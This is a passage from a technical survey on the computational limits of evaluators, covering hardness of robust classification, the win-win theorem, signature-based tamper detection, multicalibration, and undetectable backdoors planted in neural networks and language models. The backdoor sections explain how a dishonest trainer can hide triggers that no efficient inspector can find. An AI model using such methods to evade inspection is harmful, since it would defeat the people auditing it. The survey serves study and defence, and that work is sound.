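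They constructed the task in four steps.

1. They start with two distributions on a line that have the same averages but occupy different places. In a small example, distribution A takes the values 1 and −1 with equal probability. Distribution B takes the value 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 and −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, average square 1 and average cube 0, just like the standard bell curve, yet they have no value in common. The actual construction uses finer, slightly blurred versions that match the bell curve's first m moments, the averages of t, t², and so on up to tᵐ.
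2. They hide these distributions in a high-dimensional space. They choose k directions at random out of d dimensions. One class follows A along each hidden direction and the other follows B, and both classes follow the bell curve in every other direction. Someone who knows the hidden directions can check which pattern most of them fit. Small changes to the point don't affect the answer, because the gaps between A and B add up over the k directions.
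3. They count the queries needed to find the hidden directions. There are exponentially many possible choices of hidden subspace that are nearly at right angles to one another. Because the moments match, a query reveals something about only a tiny fraction of these choices. For all the others, both classes look like the same round cloud.
4. They add one coordinate that gives the class away. It is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other, so ordinary learning becomes trivial. An attacker who can move a point by slightly more than ρ can wipe out this clue, and the robust learner is left with the hidden subspace.

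The number of queries needed is at least 2 raised to a fixed power of d, even if τ is exponentially small, which is more precision than any polynomial number of real examples could provide. A learner with unlimited time needs only on the order of d examples, because it can test every candidate subspace. One weakness of the task as a model of robustness is that the robust classifier withstands only changes of size just under √(log d), while a typical example has length about √d.

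The statistical query model leaves out algorithms that depend on individual examples. One is nearest neighbour, which gives a new point the label of the closest training example. Bubeck and colleagues expected it to fail here too, because the distances from a new point to examples of the two classes have almost the same distribution. Another is solving systems of linear equations over a finite field, such as arithmetic on bits. In 2018, the only problems known to have fast solutions but need exponentially many statistical queries were of this kind. The theorem does not rule out a fast method for Bubeck and colleagues' task, though they thought finding one would be a remarkable breakthrough.

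### Hardness from a pseudorandom generator

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) drops the restriction to statistical queries and relies on a hardness assumption instead. The task is to distinguish the outputs of a pseudorandom generator from truly random strings. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient procedure that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one.

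Suppose the seeds have 100 bits and the outputs 200. Then there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ outputs among the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so a random string is almost never close to an output. A classifier with unlimited time could label a string "generated" if it differs from some output in at most 10 bits. Even if an attacker flips any 10 bits, this classifier is always right about generated strings and wrong about fewer than 2 in 1,000 random ones. But it has to try 2¹⁰⁰ seeds. If the generator is secure, no efficient classifier does noticeably better than chance, even without an attacker.

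They used the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which has a secret key, to create a task that is hard to learn but has an efficient classifier. The generator's designer multiplies two large primes, each of which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, to get N. The seed determines a starting number that is a square modulo N. The generator then repeatedly takes the square root modulo N that is itself a square, and outputs 1 if the root is odd and 0 if it is even. With N = 77 = 7 × 11 and a starting number of 4, the roots are 9, 25, 16 and 4, and the output is 1, 1, 0, 0.

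Anyone who knows the two primes can take these roots and check whether a string came from the generator. For everyone else, the string looks random even if the seed is attached. This relies on the quadratic residuosity assumption that no efficient algorithm can reliably recognise squares modulo N without the factors. The assumption would fail if factoring were easy, but it might also fail even if factoring is hard.

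By the same logarithmic argument as before, an ideal Bayesian evaluator would identify the key from a number of examples on the order of the key's length in bits. But any efficient learner does little better than guessing for some choice of primes. Here too, adding a coordinate that reveals the label makes ordinary learning easy but leaves robust learning hard.

### Hard to compute, or only hard to learn

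In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Akshay Degwekar, Preetum Nakkiran and Vinod Vaikuntanathan pointed out a gap in this construction. The key lets the classifier recognise an exact output of the generator but gives it no obvious way to repair a damaged one, so the classifier has to try every set of bits the attacker might have flipped. For a string of 1,000 bits, there are about 166 million ways to choose 3 bits and about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10. The classifier is therefore efficient only if the number of flips stays below a fixed limit that does not grow with the length of the string.

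They fixed this with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so a decoder can recover it after someone flips some of the bits. They also distinguished two situations that the earlier work had revealed.

In one construction, a robust classifier exists, but no efficient classifier is robust. Let g be a function that turns a string x into a single bit, and that no efficient algorithm can predict noticeably better than chance. Examples of one class encode x together with g(x), and examples of the other encode x together with the opposite bit. An extra bit at the front shows the class. If an attacker sets this bit to 0, the classifier has to compute g(x) to tell the classes apart. A classifier with unlimited time can decode the message and compute g(x), even after the attacker flips an eighth of the encoded bits, but an efficient classifier cannot compute g(x).

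This result needs no cryptographic assumption, because a function chosen at random has a good chance of being hard enough. But producing the examples is also slow, since whoever makes them must compute g. A one-way function, as in the bet on f(X), avoids this problem because whoever picks X can easily compute both f(X) and the hidden bit.

In the other situation, an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn. A pseudorandom function replaces g. It is easy to compute with a secret key but looks random to any efficient observer who lacks the key. Someone with the key can classify efficiently and robustly. A learner without it can't predict the function's value for a new string, even after seeing correct values for others. This assumes only that a one-way function exists.

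One might object that these tasks have little to do with robustness, because the underlying problem is hard from the start and the attacker only removes a bit that gave the answer away. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledged that the hardness in the pseudorandom-function task does not come from the perturbations. An evaluator that treated the front bit as unreliable could also report a probability of 1/2, which would be useless but not overconfident.

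Their construction from noisy parities is a better answer. A parity check on a string of bits requires the bits at certain positions to add up to an even number. In this task, strings of one class satisfy a long list of checks, and the other class consists of the same strings with every bit flipped. A learner can find all the checks from examples by solving linear equations, then classify unaltered strings perfectly and generate new ones.

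The designer of the task has also planted some short checks. In a version with 80,000-bit strings, 10,000 short checks each cover 31 positions, and no position appears in more than 31 of them. An unaltered string of the first class passes all the short checks. An unaltered string of the second class fails them all, because flipping 31 bits changes an even sum to an odd one. An attacker who flips 100 bits can change at most 3,100 of the 10,000 results, so the majority still reveals the class.

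A learner who doesn't know the short checks does much worse, because the checks it can derive typically cover about half of all positions, and a few random flips make each result nearly random. Overcoming this amounts to solving learning parity with noise, a problem with no known algorithm that stays efficient as the strings get longer. The learner has all the knowledge of the data distribution it could need, but still can't learn a robust classifier.

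If the attacker can flip a fixed fraction of the bits, even the short checks stop working. Under a stronger assumption, no efficient robust classifier exists in this setting, even for someone with unlimited time to study the list of checks in advance. Degwekar and colleagues also gave lattice-based versions, which use whole numbers instead of bits.

### The win-win theorem

To study whether tasks like these are likely to turn up in practice, Degwekar and colleagues proved a converse. If an efficient robust classifier exists for a task but no efficient learner can find one, the task yields a one-way function.

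The proof applies the attack to examples of both classes. A robust classifier still labels the altered examples correctly, so the two sets of altered examples barely overlap. No efficient algorithm can tell the sets apart, because such an algorithm would amount to an easily learned robust classifier. Any two distributions that have these properties and are easy to sample from can be used to build a one-way function, by an older theorem in cryptography. Tasks with certain other natural properties also yield a weak form of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key.

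The name "win-win" means that, for such a task, either an efficient learner can find the robust classifier or cryptographers gain a new tool. Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if a natural task such as classifying images gave rise to cryptography. They therefore suggested, optimistically, that natural tasks with a robust classifier also have an efficient way to learn one, which researchers have yet to find.

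The theorem supports this optimism only if one shares their intuition about natural tasks. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so a task that yields one would not contradict anything. The theorem also counts a task as hard only if a single efficient attack defeats every classifier that an efficient learner can produce. In practice, attackers usually tailor their attack to a particular classifier. Degwekar and colleagues did not know whether hardness against tailored attacks would also imply cryptography.

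The attacks in these constructions also take very little computation. The attacker sets one bit to zero or flips a few at random, so it needs less computing power than the evaluator. An evaluator that is short of computation can therefore lose to an optimizer that is no stronger than itself.

### When hardness protects the evaluator

Garg and colleagues use digital signatures to protect the evaluator by giving the optimizer the hard problem. Their method works as a general wrapper for existing classifiers. Suppose a classifier errs on a small fraction α of ordinary inputs and a much larger fraction β of attacked ones. In the wrapped version, each input comes with a short signature and the public key needed to check it, and an error-correcting code protects the key. The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. If the check fails, it outputs a tampering warning instead of a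 label.

An efficient attacker can't forge a signature for an altered input, and substituting its own key would require changing more bits than the rules allow. The error therefore stays at about α against efficient attackers, but an attacker with unlimited computation raises it to at least β.

Some systems can't respond with a warning. For example, a car that reads a traffic sign has to act on some interpretation of it. For these systems, Garg and colleagues designed a different task, in which the input carries many copies of the signature and the classifier always gives a label. The classifier's error is almost zero against efficient attackers and about one half against unlimited ones. They also applied the wrapper to tasks that are hard to learn robustly. For the resulting tasks, no efficient learner can produce a classifier that withstands an unlimited attacker, although a classifier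 that withstands efficient attackers exists.

Protection of this kind depends on some problems being too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve. Garg and colleagues proved that, if examples of the task are easy to generate, any real gap between what efficient and unlimited attackers can achieve provides a way to generate logic puzzles that almost certainly have a solution, but one that no efficient algorithm can find.

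It is unclear how far the idea applies to natural tasks. Photographs do not come with signatures, and Garg and colleagues left open whether hardness can protect practical image classifiers. Two of those colleagues, Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody, had already shown that when the coordinates of an input are all independent, an efficient attacker can find adversarial inputs by changing relatively few of them.

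Where the signatures work, they protect even a weak evaluator from a much faster optimizer, because a thousandfold advantage in speed is far from enough to forge one. But they only prevent small changes to a genuine input. Anyone can create a new pair of keys, so an optimizer that is free to compose an option from scratch can sign it properly and submit it.

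## Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

Digital signatures can also work against an evaluator if a dishonest party helped build it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications that it withheld from the company. But the company may have planted a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer on any application by slightly altering the application, for example in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell approvals. The bank owns the classifier and can study it for as long as it likes.

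### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of producing a model. An honest training algorithm takes the data and returns a classifier h. A dishonest one returns a classifier h̃ together with a key, and anyone with the key can efficiently turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that h̃ classifies differently. Both algorithms use random numbers, so each can produce many different classifiers from the same data. Let T be a test that outputs 1 if it raises an alarm about a classifier. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T, the difference

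$$\left|\Pr[T(h)=1]-\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]\right|$$

is negligible. This means that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse polynomial as n, roughly the length of the key, grows. A test that raises an alarm about 5% of honest classifiers then also raises one about almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it by submitting inputs and looking at the answers. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it even with access to the complete description of the model, including every weight. White-box undetectability is closer to this report's central question, because the inspector has all the information about the model and lacks only the computation needed to detect the backdoor.

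In both versions, a backdoored classifier must be about as accurate on ordinary data as one without a backdoor. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so a noticeable drop would reveal the backdoor.

### A signature that overrides the classifier

The black-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues works with any training algorithm. The backdoored classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it gives the answer of the honestly trained classifier. The attacker holds the private signing key and can sign any input by changing only the signature part. If a signature takes 500 bits and the input has a million, this changes at most one bit in 2,000.

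Queries cannot reveal the backdoor because the two classifiers agree on every input that lacks a valid signature. An inspector would have to forge a signature to find an input on which they differ, so an efficient inspector will almost certainly get the same answers from both, whatever inputs it tries. The proof assumes only that a one-way function exists, which is enough to build secure signatures.

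Reading the code does not help the inspector find a backdoored input either, because the code contains only the public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to produce them. But the code does show that the classifier checks signatures, which is suspicious in a loan model. The construction is therefore undetectable with black-box access but not with white-box access.

The backdoor is also what Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicable. Suppose the bank catches a hundred doctored applications. It now has a hundred valid signatures, but a secure signature scheme prevents anyone from using old signatures to sign a new message. The bank therefore can't doctor a new application itself, so it can't test its classifier against the attack.

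Garg and colleagues had used signatures the other way round, so that an input without a valid signature triggered a tampering warning. In both designs, anyone without the private key faces the hard problem.

### Backdoors in a network's random numbers

A white-box backdoor must leave no recognisable trace in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for a method called random Fourier features, which uses a network with one hidden layer. The trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random, leaves them fixed, and trains only the output layer. Each hidden unit computes

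$$\cos\bigl(2\pi(g\cdot x+b)\bigr),$$

where g is a list of d random numbers from a bell curve and b is a random shift.

A dishonest trainer draws g from a slightly different distribution. It looks like the usual bell-shaped cloud, but there is a secret vector s for which g·s is always extremely close to a whole number plus one half. Along the direction of s, the cloud consists of thin, evenly spaced layers, so researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Adding s to an input shifts every cosine by an odd number of half turns, which reverses its sign, so a hidden unit that gave 0.8 now gives −0.8. The output layer takes a weighted sum of the hidden units, so the sum also changes sign, and the classification flips unless the sum was almost zero. This works for any output weights, even those chosen with a method meant to make the network robust. The change to the input can also be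 sparse, because for any ε above zero, s can be limited to about d^ε of the d coordinates.

Any efficient test that recognised these networks would also distinguish the pancakes from a true bell curve. An earlier theorem shows that telling them apart is at least as hard as finding approximately short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on this problem being hard for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. But with enough hidden units, the weights determine s, so an inspector with unlimited time could work it out.

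The construction closely resembles the task in which Bubeck and colleagues hid a pattern along secret directions of a Gaussian distribution. Their result applied only to that specially designed task because the secret was in the data. Putting the secret in the weights instead allows the data to come from any task, but someone has to plant the secret.

The trainer cheats only when drawing the random numbers. Even if the bank demanded a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed program on the agreed data, it could still receive a backdoored network unless the proof also covered the random numbers. However, this backdoor is replicable because the same key s works for every input. Anyone who sees one application before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other to get s.

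Goldwasser and colleagues also gave a white-box construction for a hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The backdoored weights vary slightly more than normal along a secret direction that involves only a few of the input's coordinates. Detecting such a direction is known as sparse PCA, and it is presumed to be hard because the planted clique problem is presumed to be hard. The planted clique problem is to detect whether someone has added a group of people who all know one another to a random network of acquaintances.

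*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to pre-trained image classifiers, with a proof that compares the backdoored model to a noisy copy of the original. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) built a similar attack that they conjecture, but do not prove, is undetectable. They also note that the 2022 guarantee for ReLU networks falls short of the usual cryptographic standard. The advantage of the best efficient test shrinks to zero as the networks grow, but it may not shrink fast enough to count as negligible.

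### A model that only looks robust

Suppose someone invents a training algorithm that always returns a perfectly robust classifier. If a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in its output, every input to the resulting classifier has an adversarial neighbour, but no efficient test can distinguish that classifier from a robust one. Efficient certification of robustness would then be useless, because any procedure that certified the honest classifiers would also certify almost all of the backdoored ones. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that the argument applies to any robust training algorithm, including future ones. They therefore call for defences that neutralise backdoors without having to detect them.

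How much this rules out depends on whether the certifier can read the model's code or only query it. The signature construction works for every training algorithm but defeats only certifiers that rely on queries. A certifier that reads the code could reject any model that checks signatures. The white-box constructions defeat both types of certifier, but only for particular kinds of network, which may not be robust even when trained honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues cite some evidence that networks with random hidden layers resist attacks, but acknowledge that these networks also have natural adversarial inputs.

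### Collisions that honest models share

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, constructed a white-box backdoor for networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

1. The input is a list of n whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.
2. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of random bell-curve numbers with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. Training leaves this matrix frozen.
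3. The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by very much.

The first layer compresses n numbers into m. Random matrices are a standard tool for this because they roughly preserve the distances between points in a dataset.

The adversarial inputs in this construction are pairs of clearly different inputs for which the network gives almost the same output, the opposite of the usual kind. Bogdanov and colleagues call these inputs colliding. An evaluator that bases its scores on these outputs could give a bad option nearly the same score as a good one.

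A counting argument explains why colliding inputs exist. If z is a vector whose n entries are all +1 or −1, then Az has m entries, each typically about √n in size. The chance that all of them are smaller than κ√n is roughly κ^m when κ is small. Since there are 2ⁿ such vectors, at least one probably meets this bound as long as κ is somewhat above 2^(−n/m), which is about 10⁻³⁰ when n is 10,000 and m is 100. Adding this z to an input x hardly changes the first layer's output, because A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is almost zero. The later layers keep the difference small, so a single z gives every input a colliding partner.

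Finding z is much harder. The best known efficient algorithm reaches a κ of about √(m/n), which is 0.1 in the example. If lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm gets much below 1/√n, or 0.01. The dishonest trainer avoids the search by choosing z first and then drawing a random matrix that nearly cancels it.

This changes the distribution of the matrix slightly. Let N(A) be the number of vectors that A nearly cancels. A matrix that cancels twice as many vectors is twice as likely to come up, because twice as many choices of z can lead to it. The dishonest trainer therefore produces A with the honest probability density multiplied by

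$$\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb{E}[N(A)]}.$$

If N(A) were the same for every matrix, the honest and dishonest distributions would be identical. In cryptography based on exact arithmetic, symmetry often guarantees this or something close to it. Matrices of real numbers lack the symmetry, so the main work of the proof is to show that N(A) rarely strays far from its average. It follows that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage any test can have, is at most of order

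$$\sqrt{m/n},$$

up to a logarithmic factor.

A simple test comes close to this limit. Forcing A to cancel z makes its entries slightly too small, so their squares add up to about mn − m on average instead of mn. In the example, this is 999,900 instead of 1,000,000, while chance alone moves the total by about 1,400 either way. An inspector who checks the total will therefore do only a little better than guessing. This guarantee is weaker than the cryptographic standard, which requires a negligible advantage, but stronger in that it holds against inspectors with unlimited computation.

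Honest models must therefore have colliding inputs too. Otherwise, an inspector with unlimited time could try all 2ⁿ vectors and tell honest models from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. The two kinds of model differ in whether the trainer knows a colliding vector, and the weights contain almost no evidence of that.

An ideal Bayesian evaluator would know every colliding pair, so it would not mistake x + z for x. But it would learn almost nothing about the trainer's honesty, because the evidence from the weights is the ratio N(A)/E[N(A)], which is usually close to 1. If the evaluator initially assigned a 1% probability to cheating and the ratio was 1.1, that probability would rise to about 1.1%. A bounded evaluator would be about equally suspicious, but it couldn't find the collisions.

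A faster computer would not help an outside optimizer much, since no machine can try all 2^10,000 vectors. If nobody planted z, the collisions are harmless because neither side can find them. The danger comes from the trainer's secret knowledge of z, much as it comes from the seller's secret knowledge in the financial products that Arora and colleagues described.

### How much the secret is worth

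An attacker gains little from a secret if other people can do just as well without it. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define the strength of a backdoor as a ratio:

$$\text{strength}=\frac{\text{smallest output distance an efficient outsider can achieve}}{\text{largest output distance the key holder gets}}.$$

A strength above 1 means the key gives its holder an advantage. If outsiders had unlimited computation, they could find z by exhaustive search, so the strength could never exceed 1.

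By this standard, the random Fourier feature backdoor of 2022 fails. Bogdanov and colleagues report that its strength is below 1, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. The same attack must also work on honest networks of this type, because otherwise it would efficiently detect the backdoor. The honest networks are therefore not robust either, so this construction does not show a fragile model passing for a robust one. Its proof of undetectability still holds, but the key gives its holder little advantage.

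For the new construction, the strength is at least roughly

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\beta},$$

where β measures how unevenly the later layers can stretch distances. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this is about 10²⁷ divided by β. Depth can make β large. With a common choice of activation function, each layer may multiply it by 100, so ten layers could reduce the guaranteed strength to about 10⁷. More compression helps the attacker twice over, because a larger n/m makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect.

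The guarantee is much weaker at small sizes. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on 784-pixel pictures of clothing, with a frozen first layer that compressed each picture to 256 numbers. A simple classifier on the network's output was about 89% accurate, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models, so the frozen layer did not prevent useful learning. They also showed an altered picture of a boot for which the network's output was closer to the original's output than a different boot's output was. But at this size 2^(n/m) is only about 8, while √(nm) is about 448, so the theorem does not guarantee the key holder any advantage. They left the statistical distance at specific sizes for future work.

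Bogdanov and colleagues tested how hard it is to find collisions on single matrices with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows. Multiplying the planted vector by the matrix gave a result hundreds of millions of times shorter than the best that three search algorithms could find. A fourth, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, also failed at suitable settings in tests with up to 50 columns. However, the planted vectors in the first comparison were much better than any that a matrix of that size is likely to have without a backdoor, so an inspector with unlimited time could detect them. They think it plausible that no efficient inspector could, but have not proved it.

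The same asymmetry also has a legitimate use. A trainer who plants z can later reveal it to prove that they trained the model, because nobody else could have produced z efficiently.

### Backdoors in obfuscated models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) proves white-box undetectability for any training algorithm, provided that the trainer obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might do this for honest reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs have the same size and the same output on every input, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions.

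A backdoored program and an honest one give different outputs on some inputs, so the proof compares each with a third, hypothetical program. The backdoored program contains a long number that a pseudorandom generator produces from a short seed, and its trigger activates only on an input that includes this seed. The hypothetical program contains a truly random number instead. If the generator is secure, no efficient inspector can tell these two programs apart. A truly random number almost certainly has no seed, so the hypothetical program's trigger never activates, and the program behaves exactly like the honest one. Obfuscation then makes the hypothetical and honest programs indistinguishable, so the backdoored program is also indistinguishable from the honest one. Adding a signature check to the trigger also makes the backdoor non-replicable.

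This generality depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, which needs stronger assumptions than the existence of one-way functions. The known methods are far too slow for practical use, and the trainer also has to convert the network into a circuit of logical operations and back again. Most importantly, the honest model in the comparison must be obfuscated too, so the theorem doesn't cover ordinary networks, and a buyer could avoid its conclusion by refusing obfuscated ones. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. For language models, they also assume a way to hide a message in an ordinary-looking prompt, and they leave non-replicability for later work.

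Checking a model's inputs as it runs has a similar limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a cryptographic assumption, for some models no filter that uses much less computation than the model itself can screen out every harmful input.

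## The view that passing a stated class of tests is enough

The backdoor proofs show that no efficient test can distinguish some backdoored models from honest ones. An evaluator built in good faith could aim for the same kind of indistinguishability. Its probabilities might be wrong about individual cases, but no test in a stated class could distinguish them from the true ones. People who take this approach choose the tests first, for example one for each subgroup in a list, and then build an evaluator that provably passes all of them. They give up on matching the ideal Bayesian posterior.

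### Calibration and its stronger forms

The oldest such test is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast. Let p(x) be the predicted probability for a case x, and let y be the outcome, either 1 or 0. Calibration requires that for every value v the predictor uses,

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid p(x)=v] = v.$$

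This is a weak requirement. If it rains on exactly every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated but has missed the pattern. Checking the even-numbered days separately would expose her. So let C be a list of subgroups, and let 1_S(x) be 1 if x belongs to the subgroup S and 0 otherwise. A predictor is multiaccurate with tolerance α if, for every S in C,

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[1_S(x)\,(y-p(x))]\bigr| \le \alpha.$$

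Multicalibration applies the same condition to each part of a subgroup that receives the same prediction. For every S in C and every value v,

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[1_S(x)\,1_{p(x)=v}\,(y-p(x))]\bigr| \le \alpha.$$

Suppose every patient in a hospital has a 50% chance of survival, and a predictor tosses a coin once for each patient to predict 0 or 1. The predictions average about one half on any short list of large subgroups, so the predictor is multiaccurate. It is far from multicalibrated, because about half of the patients for whom it predicts 0 will survive.

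Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, extended the idea from subgroups to arbitrary tests. A test A looks at a case and an outcome and answers 1 or 0. The outcome is either the real one, y, or a simulated one, ỹ, which is 1 with probability p(x). The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if, for every test A in the class,

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(x,y)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde y)=1]\bigr| \le \alpha.$$

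If the class contains every efficient test, nobody with limited computation can refute the predictor by comparing its simulated outcomes with real ones.

### How much a test may see

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access and illustrate them with a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. In the table, s is the size of the largest test, q is the number of times a test may query the program, and d is the length of a patient's description.

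| Level | What the board sees | Size of a program that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| No access | A patient and an outcome | About s/α² |
| Sample access | Also the prediction for that patient | About s/α² |
| Oracle access | Also predictions for any other patients it asks about | s times q to a power of order 1/α² |
| Code access | The whole program | d to a power that is exponential in 1/α² |

The first level is equivalent to multiaccuracy and the second to multicalibration, after small adjustments to the tolerance. A subgroup S can be turned into a test that answers 1 when x is in S and the outcome is 1. Conversely, a test can be turned into two subgroups, the cases where it would answer 1 if the outcome were good and the cases where it would answer 1 if the outcome were bad.

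At these two levels, the program needs to be only about 1/α² times as large as the tests, however complicated the true probabilities are. The approach is attractive mainly because an evaluator can pass simple tests without modelling a complicated world.

The top two levels require much more computation. Dwork and colleagues proved that a program at the oracle-access level cannot, in general, run in time polynomial in the tests' running time and 1/α. The proof assumes that counting the groups of k mutual acquaintances among n people takes a number of steps that grows like n to a power proportional to k. A second proof uses only the milder assumption that some problems solvable with polynomial memory have no efficient randomized algorithm, but it applies to a much smaller tolerance and to outcomes that are slow to generate.

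The proofs work because a test can use the program's computing power. They divide the patients into types, and the outcomes for each type encode the answers to a slightly harder problem than the type before. A test for the second type could not solve the second problem alone, but it can solve it by querying the program about patients of the first type. The test for the third type uses the program's answers about the second, and so on. A program that passes all these tests must therefore solve the hardest problem, even though each test does little computation of its own.

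This extra power comes from choosing questions after seeing the case. If the board has to ask its questions beforehand and keep only a short summary of the answers, a somewhat larger class of sample-access tests can do the same job. Dwork and colleagues conclude that anyone auditing the risk scores used in courts should at least be able to query the program. Optimizers can often query the evaluator too, and choose inputs based on its answers. Multicalibration covers inputs chosen this way only if the rule for choosing them belongs to the stated class.

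### Correcting a predictor one test at a time

The basic algorithm for passing a class of tests is short:

1. Start by predicting 1/2 for every case.
2. Search the class for a test that the predictor fails by more than α. If there is none, stop.
3. Correct the predictions for the cases that the test picks out, keep them between 0 and 1, and return to step 2.

Suppose the test concerns a subgroup S, and let Δ = E[1_S(x)(y − p(x))] be the violation. The correction adds Δ to the prediction for every member of S. To measure progress, let p\*(x) be the true probability for case x and consider the squared error E[(p\*(x) − p(x))²]. Nobody can observe this quantity, but expanding the square shows that each correction reduces it by at least

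$$2\Delta^2-\Delta^2\Pr[S]\;\ge\;\Delta^2\;>\;\alpha^2.$$

Keeping predictions between 0 and 1 can only reduce the error further. For example, suppose S contains 40% of all cases, the prediction there is 0.5, and the true probability is 0.9. The violation is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the prediction rises to 0.66 and the squared error falls by about 0.041. With α = 0.1, the guaranteed drop is 0.01.

Since the squared error is always between 0 and 1, the algorithm stops within 1/α² rounds, which is 100 for α = 0.1. If it starts by predicting 1/2 everywhere, 25 rounds are enough, because the initial squared error is at most 1/4. Dwork and colleagues use a correction half as large, which guarantees three quarters of the drop in squared error per round. The same argument works at all four levels of access, with the tests' queries in each round answered using the current predictor.

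### Where the computation hides

The number of rounds is small, but step 2 may take a very long time. Suppose each case has 100 yes-or-no features, and a subgroup is defined by requiring "yes", requiring "no" or allowing either for each feature. There are then 3¹⁰⁰ subgroups, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, far too many to check one by one.

The data requirement is modest compared with the computation required. Noarov and Roth (2026) proved in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* that the number of examples needed to pass a finite class of sample-access tests grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, divided by α². For 3¹⁰⁰ tests and α = 0.1, that is about 11,000 examples, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Robust classification has the same imbalance between data and computation.

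In practice, a learning algorithm has to replace the exhaustive search. Multiaccuracy and multicalibration both require a "weak agnostic learner" for the class, according to *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2023). Whenever some member of the class correlates noticeably with the predictor's errors, this learner must find a function that correlates with them at least a little. For many rich classes, nobody knows an efficient such learner. If the evaluator's learner is unreliable, the algorithm may stop too early, and an optimizer with a better search may find a test that the evaluator still fails.

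### What passing the tests buys

The guarantee also covers decisions. Suppose someone treats p(x) as the true probability and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. In the simulated world, where outcomes really do follow p(x), no rule can do better. Gopalan and colleagues therefore use tests that compare the loss from this action with the loss from an alternative rule c. If these tests give nearly the same result on real and simulated outcomes, then acting on p(x) is also nearly as good as c in the real world:

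$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss from acting on } p(x)] \;\le\; \min_{c}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{loss from } c(x)]+\varepsilon.$$

One predictor can match the lowest loss achieved by any rule in the stated class for many different loss functions at once, so whoever trains it does not need to know how people will use it. For the losses behind common methods such as linear and logistic regression, calibration together with multiaccuracy is enough, and Gopalan and colleagues found that achieving both takes little more computation than multiaccuracy alone. But the guarantee compares the predictor only with rules in the stated class, so a rule that requires more computation may do far better.

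### Small groups and the effect of searching

The tolerance α limits the error on a subgroup after weighting by the subgroup's size. If S contains a fraction 1/N of all cases, the average error within S can be N times as large:

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[y-p(x)\mid x\in S]\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{1/N}=\alpha N.$$

With α = 0.001, the limit is 0.01 for a tenth of the cases and 0.1 for a hundredth. For a thousandth it is 1, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot be off by more than 1.

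An optimizer produces small groups of this kind. If it takes the highest-scoring of a thousand cases, it is choosing from roughly the top thousandth. Even if the class includes that group, the predictor could be completely wrong on it. A similar ratio applies to quantilizers, which limit optimization by picking at random from a top fraction of the options. Keeping the average error at 0.01 on a group containing one case in a million would require an α of 10⁻⁸, which would raise the limit on the number of rounds from a million to 10¹⁶.

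Multicalibration as defined above has an even simpler loophole. A predictor could give each case one of 1,000 scores at random. Each score would cover about 0.1% of the cases, so with α = 0.001 the predictor would pass almost automatically. Dwork and colleagues close it by limiting the average error within each part of a subgroup, excusing only parts that together make up at most a fraction α of the subgroup. This stricter standard requires tests with a tolerance that shrinks as the smallest subgroup gets smaller.

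Multicalibration gives no guarantee for groups outside the class or for inputs from another distribution, whatever the value of α. For example, a spam filter's multicalibration on last year's mail gives no guarantee about a new message written by a spammer, because that message isn't drawn from last year's mail.

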